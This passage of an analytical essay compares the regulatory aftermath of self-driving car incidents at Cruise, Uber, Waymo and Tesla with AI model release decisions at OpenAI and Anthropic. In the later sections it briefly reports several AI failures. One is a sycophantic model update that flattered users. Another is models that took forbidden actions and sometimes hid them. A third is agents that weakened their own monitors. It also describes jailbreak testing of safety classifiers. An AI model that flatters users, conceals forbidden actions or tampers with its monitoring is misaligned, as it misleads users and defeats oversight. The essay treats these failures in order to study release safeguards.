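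The charge does not necessarily contradict the law firm's finding. It alleged an intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation, and any one of the three was enough. Cruise could therefore accept the charge without admitting to a plan to hide the dragging from every regulator. But the admission undercuts any claim that the written omission was a clerical mistake. In their announcement, prosecutors named only the company as a defendant and did not explain whose intent they relied on.

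### Penalties, departures and the end of the robotaxi business

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in California |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise told NHTSA it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise filed a recall of 950 automated driving systems |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announced that it would cut 24 per cent of its staff |
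| 20 June 2024 | The CPUC approved a settlement with a $112,500 penalty |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA signed a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty |
| November 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
| 10 December 2024 | GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work |

Vogt resigned, and by January 2024, 11 employees directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators had left Cruise. Prosecutors later said that one of their reasons for settling was that the employees it had identified as responsible had left.

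The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding the full facts for 15 days and of misleading the public by claiming, in its blog post of 24 October, to have shared information "proactively". Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise eventually agreed to the total of $112,500, the most the commission could impose (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise also promised the state more data on future collisions (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*). The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024), so Quinn Emanuel's review remained the fullest public account of what Cruise's employees knew.

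NHTSA announced its penalty on 30 September 2024 (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). The conditions were probably more demanding than the fine. For at least two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on its cars' mileage, software updates and traffic violations. It also had to tell NHTSA which safety measurements would lead it to expand or cut back its operations. The criminal settlement added a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors for three years.

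GM ended the robotaxi business less than a month after the criminal settlement. It said expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. It planned to merge Cruise's technical work into its own driver assistance programme and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

### Did concealment cost more than the crash?

Koopman writes that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, not the crash itself, was arguably the main reason it had to shut down its operations, and adds that "the cover-up is always worse". Quinn Emanuel similarly called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

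In direct payments, the crash cost Cruise more than its disclosure failures did. The three penalties for incomplete or misleading disclosure total about $2.1 million, while Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million to settle over the crash, according to SFist. These sums are small beside the loss of the permit and of GM's support, so whether the disclosure failures did Cruise more harm than the crash depends mainly on what caused those losses.

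The DMV based the suspension on Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging and on the car's behaviour, which raised concerns that Cruise's driverless cars could not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in an incident. State rules require the DMV to suspend a testing permit immediately if public safety demands it, so a full account on 3 October might have led to an earlier suspension.

NHTSA's response also suggests that candour would not have protected Cruise from scrutiny. The agency had the full video within a day, and two weeks later it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, including two it knew about only from social media. Cruise would also have had to recall its software even if it had been open about the crash.

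Concealment may have mattered more to how long the suspension lasted. By 2 November, Cruise had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still after the impact. Cruise might have been able to argue for returning within months if the dragging had been the DMV's only concern, but the DMV also required it to explain why it had not initially shared complete information and what it had changed since. Officials were also angry. The day before the suspension, a political consultant told Cruise that the DMV did not believe it had seen the full video and was considering revoking the permit, though he had heard this second-hand from the governor's office.

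GM's decision to stop funding Cruise is harder to attribute to the withheld information. Cruise had not resumed driverless rides for the public by December 2024, while Waymo had continued to expand, so the suspension probably weakened Cruise's case for more money. But GM gave commercial reasons, and Cruise was costing it more than $1 billion a year, so GM might have made the same decision even if Cruise had fully disclosed the crash.

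## Who checks a company's claim that a vehicle is ready or repaired?

Cruise said in November 2023 that new software would have stopped its car from dragging the pedestrian. When a company says that a car is ready for the road, or that it has fixed a fault, its own engineers have often run the only tests. US regulators can examine the claim, but usually only after the car is in service. The NTSB warned about this weakness after the Tempe crash. It was still evident in two later cases, Tesla's certification of a taxi without a steering wheel and Waymo's attempt to stop its cars from passing school buses.

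### What officials knew about Uber's tests

Arizona never reviewed Uber's plans for testing there. An executive order of August 2015 let companies run automated cars with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct the car's movement if necessary, and companies did not have to apply for permission. A second order, which the governor signed 17 days before the crash, required companies running cars with nobody on board to state in writing that the cars met federal standards and could reach a safe state after a failure. Uber did not have to submit a statement because it had a safety driver in each car. The NTSB found that Arizona's transport department had no process for verifying these statements.

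At the federal level, NHTSA's guidance only encouraged developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment covering 12 areas, such as how a car detects objects and what it does when a system fails. NHTSA published no evaluation of these reports. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, so at least 46 of the 62 developers to which California had given test permits had not.

Federal safety standards did not provide this check. Uber's Volvo still met every applicable standard after Uber added its own automated driving system. Uber could also switch off the car's automatic braking without violating the standards, because they did not require that feature.

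Some states questioned companies more closely. California required training for safety drivers and prior testing in controlled conditions, and its officials could demand more documents before granting a permit. The Tempe crash strongly influenced Pennsylvania's guidance, which the state published four months later. Applying there was voluntary, but six companies did, and the state asked all six for more information before approving them. To test above 25 mph, a company needed either a second person in the front or extra training for a lone driver. Every developer testing in the state by late 2019 used two people.

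Under Pennsylvania's rules, reviewers would at least have asked about Uber's use of only one safety driver per car. But reviewers can also miss problems. California had approved Cruise's driverless cars before one of them dragged a pedestrian.

### The recommendation NHTSA declined

In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require the self-assessments from anyone testing an unfinished automated system on public roads (recommendation H-19-47). It also asked the agency to evaluate them continually and decide whether each plan had appropriate safeguards, including monitoring of safety drivers (H-19-48). The NTSB asked Arizona to require testers to apply for a permit and have experts judge each application before granting one, and it asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

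NHTSA (2020) declined the following March. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information and called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to record its response as acceptable. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the NTSB rated the response unacceptable.

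NHTSA had a point about measurement, since the NTSB itself acknowledged that a car's ability to detect and classify objects is hard to score. But the NTSB had asked mainly about safeguards, and many of those can be judged without such a score. For example, an official reading Uber's plan in early 2018 could have asked who was watching the video of its test drivers, who worked alone.

A company may also fail to follow its written plan. Uber had a rule against phone use and a policy of random drug tests but enforced neither consistently. A self-assessment listing both might have looked reassuring, so a useful review would also have to check enforcement records.

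### Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's petition

In late 2026, US carmakers still certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. They do not need a regulator to approve a design first (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). A company whose car does not meet a standard can petition NHTSA for an exemption.

Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, complied with all "applicable" federal safety standards. It began commercial service with a few of the cars in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine the process and technical data Tesla relied on. NHTSA will also consider how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply to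 the car.

Amazon's Zoox petitioned NHTSA before putting its own taxi without a steering wheel into commercial service, and the agency approved a limited deployment in July 2026. Zoox had to wait for that decision, while Tesla could carry passengers during the audit. Tesla had told NHTSA that it would expand gradually, so a quick audit could still finish before most of its cars are in service.

Opening an audit does not mean that Tesla did anything wrong. NHTSA is also proposing to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system can drive, which would settle part of the dispute in favour of designs like Tesla's. The dispute is mainly about missing controls rather than whether the software drives safely.

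### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software normally did this until an update introduced a fault. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files for a recall.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The feature relied on predictions of what other road users would do, and Waymo changed how its software made those predictions in a release dated 20 August 2025. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this problem before the change.

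| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First case that Waymo later traced to the fault |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opened an investigation after news coverage of a case in Atlanta |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installed a software fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at school travel times |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 automated driving systems |
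| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passed a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer |
| 25 March 2026 | Another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars |

The school district may have concluded too soon that Waymo's fix had failed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, and that the district counted five violations between then and 20 November. But Waymo only began installing the fix on 5 November and finished 12 days later, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

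Later incidents are harder to explain that way. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a test, and its transport director said two or three more violations followed. On 12 January, also after the fix, a car stopped correctly but then acted on a remote agent's wrong answer. The NTSB counted five other vehicles that passed the same bus, so human drivers were making the same mistake. The board later added the March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

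Waymo and NHTSA also defined the problem differently. Waymo's recall covered cars that moved off again because their software classified them as being in the way. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covered any Waymo car that passed a school bus while the bus was loading or unloading or had its stop arm out, whatever the reason. The January incident fits NHTSA's definition but not the mechanism Waymo described. Waymo could have fully repaired the August fault, and its cars could still have passed school buses for other reasons.

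NHTSA's new query will also examine what caused the later incidents. The agency said "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025 but kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The district's public figures cannot account for that majority, because 19 of the 24 violations it had recorded by mid-January happened by 20 November. Most of the later incidents must have happened after mid-January, or come from other cities or Waymo's own records.

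### What evidence does a repair need?

In its recall report, Waymo says it released the fix after "successful validation" but does not describe the tests. An outsider would want several kinds of evidence, because no single kind is complete.

Engineers can replay the original event by feeding the recorded sensor data to the new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. A replay shows whether the new software handles a failure the engineers already know about. But the recording contains only what the sensors detected along the path the car took. If the new software brakes earlier, the car would be in a different place and other people might react differently, so engineers have to simulate the rest. In Waymo's case, replaying the autumn incidents would not have tested what happens when the software stops correctly and a remote agent gives the wrong answer.

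A fix that works only on the recorded event is less likely to pass if the company also tests it on close variants. Volvo did this when it simulated 20 versions of Elaine Herzberg's movements. For Waymo, useful variants would include different bus models, light patterns, road layouts and directions of approach. The four-hour December test in Austin used two Waymo cars and buses from several manufacturers. Waymo and the district also collected data on different light patterns, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

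Even a well-designed test can be too short to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in every 1,000, and testers stage one encounter a minute for four hours. The chance of seeing at least one failure in those 240 encounters is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21 per cent. The engineers also choose which variants to test, so they may leave out a cause they have not thought of, such as the impatient drivers who queue behind a bus on the road but not in a parking lot.

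Monitoring the cars in normal service can catch causes that nobody anticipated, but it exposes the public to them and takes time. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, about one every four days. If citations occur independently at an average rate of r a day, the chance of none in t days is e^(−rt), which falls to 5 per cent when rt is about 3. By the author's calculation, 13 days without a citation would have been good evidence that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen by 90 per cent would have taken about 18 weeks without one, assuming the cars met school buses as often as before.

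Waymo filed its recall 23 days after it finished installing the fix, which was too soon to demonstrate such a large improvement from citations alone. That week, it made the more modest public claim that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). That could be true even though violations continued.

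NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the fix does not disprove the claim either. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 37 weeks of school passed between then and the query. Even if weekly incidents had fallen by two-thirds, most would still have come after the fix. A meaningful comparison needs the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested for every car.

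That number would also help settle whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that they were, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars committed school bus violations perhaps ten times as often as people did.

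Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo told Reuters and TechCrunch in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. That period includes about 20 weeks of school. If the record is complete and the cars kept encountering school buses as often, this would be good evidence of a large improvement. But a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses. The first known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, led to no citation.

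### Restricting the cars in the meantime

A company can limit where and when its cars drive until it has better evidence that a repair works. Waymo did this after an empty car drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The same day, it restricted driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It then filed a recall covering 3,791 automated driving systems while still developing the final remedy (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

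Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request.

Under the request, Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service each school day, including the busiest commuting times. Avoiding flooded roads interrupts service much less. As intermediate options, Koopman suggests putting safety drivers back in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to steer the cars away from buses. Either would have given children some protection that did not depend on the software fix.

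### The case for letting companies certify themselves

The best argument for self-certification is speed. Waymo decided on its software fix on 30 October 2025 and began installing it six days later. If the company had needed NHTSA's approval first, the faulty version might have stayed on the road for weeks longer. Regulators could avoid that delay by letting companies install urgent fixes without prior approval and restricting the cars until the company has shown that the fix works.

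Waymo's engineers also understood the fault better than anyone outside the company could. They found the interaction between two parts of the software within weeks. But that knowledge did not help the company anticipate the January failure, which involved a person. An outside reviewer who knew little about the code could have asked what happens when a remote agent gives the wrong answer. In December, a month before that incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance, but the company had already installed its fix.

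Regulators have too few engineers to examine every software release from every company, and an approval can quickly go out of date. After Waymo's August update, for example, the miles its cars had driven safely on earlier software were poor evidence about the new version. Officials could instead examine how a company tests and releases updates, and audit a sample of those updates. Koopman also proposes a federal standard with road tests for high-risk situations such as school buses, red lights and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA a firmer basis for recalls.

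NHTSA can already demand evidence from companies after the fact, and those that refuse face civil penalties of up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they certify. But the agency's first school bus investigation began with a news report, and much of the public evidence since then has come from a school district that had installed cameras to catch human drivers. If the agency meets its eight-month target for the new query, it will finish in July 2027, about 20 months after Waymo said every affected car had the fix.

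## Which findings apply to the decision to release an AI model?

Waymo's engineers judged their own school bus fix, and AI developers also run most of the tests on the models they release. The vehicle cases suggest five questions to ask about a model's release.

| What happened with the vehicles | Question for an AI release |
|---|---|
| Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking and relied on a lone safety driver | Which safeguard did the developer remove or loosen, and what replaced it? |
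| The Tempe safety driver looked up about a second before impact | Can a person notice a problem and act in time? |
| Cruise's leaders kept the fleet running because they thought the data did not justify stopping | What would stop the rollout, and who can order it? |
| Arizona never reviewed Uber's testing plans | Who outside the company checked? |
| Waymo's cars passed school buses after the fix | How does the developer verify a repair? |

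Most of the public record on AI releases comes from the developers themselves. Their admissions of problems therefore deserve more trust than their reassurances, as was the case with the reviews Cruise commissioned.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic and flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

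The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

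OpenAI therefore loosened a safeguard without deciding to. Uber's engineers knew they were switching off automatic braking, but they too made separate changes whose combined effect nobody examined. Only a test of the finished model could have revealed OpenAI's problem, which would not have appeared in a list of intended changes. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

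Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' impressions and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The numbers were a poor guide because people often like flattery. The preference that pushed the model towards sycophancy during training probably also raised its scores in the A/B test. A larger test would have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence. Uber had a similar problem when it counted riders' "bad experiences", because a car that never brakes hard can feel smoother and still be more dangerous.

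The testers' doubts were much vaguer than Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time. A company that cancelled every launch that felt slightly off to someone might never launch anything. OpenAI does not say how many testers objected or how often such hunches had been wrong before, so it is hard to tell whether the decision to launch was unreasonable at the time.

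The post-mortem shows that OpenAI had no rule for stopping a launch over this kind of doubt. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and the company used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers.

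OpenAI reversed the launch quickly. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By contrast, Cruise kept its driverless cars on California's roads for three weeks after its crash, until the state intervened.

A rollback is also easier to verify than a new repair because people have already used the old version, but that version may still have faults. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update, and it described the restored version only as having "more balanced responses". The post-mortem includes no test results for that version and no mention of an outside check.

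### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, through Project Glasswing. During testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The system card Anthropic published with the model describes its abilities and risks, and how the company reached the decision.

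For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread use inside the company, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff received an early version on 24 February. The Tempe crash happened during testing, which supports reviewing a model before widespread internal use. But a single day is short, and Anthropic itself decided whether the model had passed.

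Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model from the public, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, the company assessed risks such as chemical and biological weapons and models that act against their developers' intentions, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Managers restricted the release anyway because of the model's hacking ability.

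The choice looks sound, but it depended on the people who made it. Philip Koopman's argument about car companies applies here. Without minimum requirements that hold whatever the cost, a company under more financial strain could follow the same policy and release the same model. But no policy can list every dangerous ability in advance, and managers need room to respond to surprises. Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments increasingly rested on subjective judgment, and that oversights it found late in testing could have led it to underestimate the model.

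### Fable 5 and its filters

Anthropic released a public model of the same class on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic (2026) describes the release as one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a restricted group.

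The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. The company also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

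Anthropic had thus replaced one barrier, restricted access, with another, the classifiers. Uber had replaced Volvo's braking largely with a person's attention, whereas the classifiers work whether or not anyone is watching. Uber also restricted its emergency braking partly to avoid false alarms, while Anthropic accepted many at launch, including blocks on nearly all biology questions. Anthropic could tolerate them because a false alarm from a classifier results in a weaker answer, while one from a car's brakes can cause a rear-end collision.

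An outside partner tested the classifiers with single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks and writing attack code, both with and without 30 publicly known tricks for evading safeguards. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. People in a paid bug-hunting programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in brief testing.

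A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak sets only a loose limit on how often testers would find one. If they find them at a steady average rate, the result makes a rate above about one per 330 hours unlikely, by the same arithmetic that applied to Waymo's citations. A thousand attackers could match that testing time in an hour. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. The case for release therefore also depended on how well Anthropic could detect attacks after launch, which earlier tests could not fully measure.

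In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company rewrote the filter's rules to exempt more harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the filter. In testing, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model, but requests in areas such as virology and toxicology were still sent there.

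This account answers most of the first question in the table by identifying the safeguard, the reason for changing it and the protection that remained. But the 85 per cent figure measures convenience. On safety, Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for dangerous content, but it doesn't give figures for how much of that content the old and new versions missed. An outsider would need both figures to know how much protection the change removed.

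### The government's intervention

The US government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. President Donald Trump had recently signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to new models before their release. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the later intervention, notes that the final order cut the access period to 30 days and barred any mandatory licensing.

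| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump's executive order called for a voluntary framework |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using either model |
| 13 June | Anthropic suspended both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government let trusted partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, a limited launch |
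| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models |
| 8 July | Axios reported government approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it |

The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreign employees of US companies and foreign partners working on cyber defence.

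Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company replied that other models on the market posed the same risks and that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to a recall. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

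The government moved far faster than NHTSA does with a recall query. The power to stop a release quickly is valuable if a model can help people attack computer systems. But NHTSA publishes documents that show the manufacturer and the public what defect it alleges, whereas the dispute over how serious the jailbreak was took place largely out of public view.

The reasons for ending the ban were just as unclear. On 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The passage that Tech Policy Press quoted doesn't describe any test. Defenders lost useful tools for more than two weeks, with little reason if the jailbreak was trivial. If it was serious, outsiders do not know what Anthropic repaired or how anyone confirmed the repair.

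Critics say the administration has created a licensing system despite the order's promise. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, relying partly on OpenAI's statement that it limited the GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

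A developer that had just watched the government force a rival's models offline would have found the request hard to refuse, even though it was not legally binding. In October, the same think-tank author, Conner (2026), wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Axios (2026) reports in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* that Trump had earlier delayed the order because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

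The AI framework lets officials examine models early, as the NTSB wanted NHTSA to do with vehicle testing plans, but companies and the public also need to know what standard officials apply. Otherwise, a developer cannot prepare for the check, and nobody can tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. As with Quinn Emanuel's review of Cruise, the value of this access will depend on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish findings the company dislikes.

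### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, by themselves. Like a safety driver, a person who approves an agent's actions or reviews its work must spot rare errors made by a system that usually works.

An agent has a big advantage over a moving car because it can stop and wait. A developer can require an agent to ask permission before deleting files or sending data outside the company, much as Koopman wanted Cruise's cars to do after a collision.

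Waiting for a person's answer does not guarantee that the answer will be right, as the mistake by Waymo's remote worker in Austin showed. Someone reviewing an AI agent's action needs enough information and time to understand what the action will do.

Repeated requests can also reduce a reviewer's attention. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, its supervisor would see a dangerous one about once every two working weeks, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Dangerous requests would be far rarer than the software's misses in the experiments on automation complacency, and people who use agents usually want to do other work while the agent runs. Those experiments used simulated gauges, so we can't use them to predict how many bad requests a software engineer would approve, but they are a good reason not to count each approval as a reliable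 safeguard.

The amount of work to review is another problem that safety drivers did not have. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. If that team had five people working 40 days each, and checking code takes a tenth as long as writing it, one person would need 20 working days to review what the agent produced in one day. A company could use automated tests and have people examine only the riskiest parts, but it could not then say that people had reviewed the whole change.

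Even an attentive reviewer may lack the power to stop a release. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before the launch, but the company overruled them.

Developers therefore also use software to monitor agents. Such software can check far more work than people can, provided that it is independent of the agent, the way Volvo's braking system was independent of Uber's software. The Mythos Preview system card reports rare cases in which models took forbidden actions and, more rarely, seemed to hide them. It also says that Anthropic had been at risk of overestimating how reliably it could monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Some developers' agents have weakened the systems that monitored them. If an agent can alter its monitor, the monitor may fail when it is most needed, leaving a tired human reviewer as the only protection.

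### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that described several delays. News reports partly confused these delays with one another. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, but Johnson wrote that it applied to a model's public release.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
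| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves its filters against misuse |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days, as an experiment |

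Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to Anthropic, no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the pretraining delay. Uber and Cruise, by contrast, paused only after serious crashes. Amodei also said the company would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security in January was unsatisfactory.

The announcement gives outsiders no standard for judging that progress. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage stating that Anthropic required better alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions) and better security than it had at the time, but not how much better. A commenter asked how anyone could know that the pause was real, since the company might have just finished one training run and planned to spend the time refining the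 result. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a sham. Embedded evaluators could determine more directly whether the pause was real if Anthropic let them see its computing records and report on them.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect the six-week delay to have little effect on the pace of AI. In their model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

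The waiting period would have a larger effect. According to the forecasting model, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration in that research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the group that made them favours a full pause as soon as possible.

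The six-week delay can be useful even if it has only a small effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Judged by those aims, the delay succeeds if the weights are harder to steal in January, whether or not other companies have slowed down.

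### Competition among developers

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take an interest in the practice. He admits that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this his main objection. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he thinks getting rivals to match them is not worth speeding up the field.

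Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave a numerical example of this reasoning. If AI development has an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60 per cent chance with anyone else, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This conclusion assumes that rivals would not slow down in response and that a company can fairly compare its own safety with that of its competitors.

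Kyle Vogt's faith in Cruise's cars is a reason to doubt the second assumption. A developer convinced that its own leadership makes AI safer will, like him, want strong evidence before it stops. This strengthens the case for giving someone else the power to decide, although it does not show that the developer is wrong.

Competition also makes delay harmful to a company, or at least makes it seem so. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

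### What a staged release can reveal

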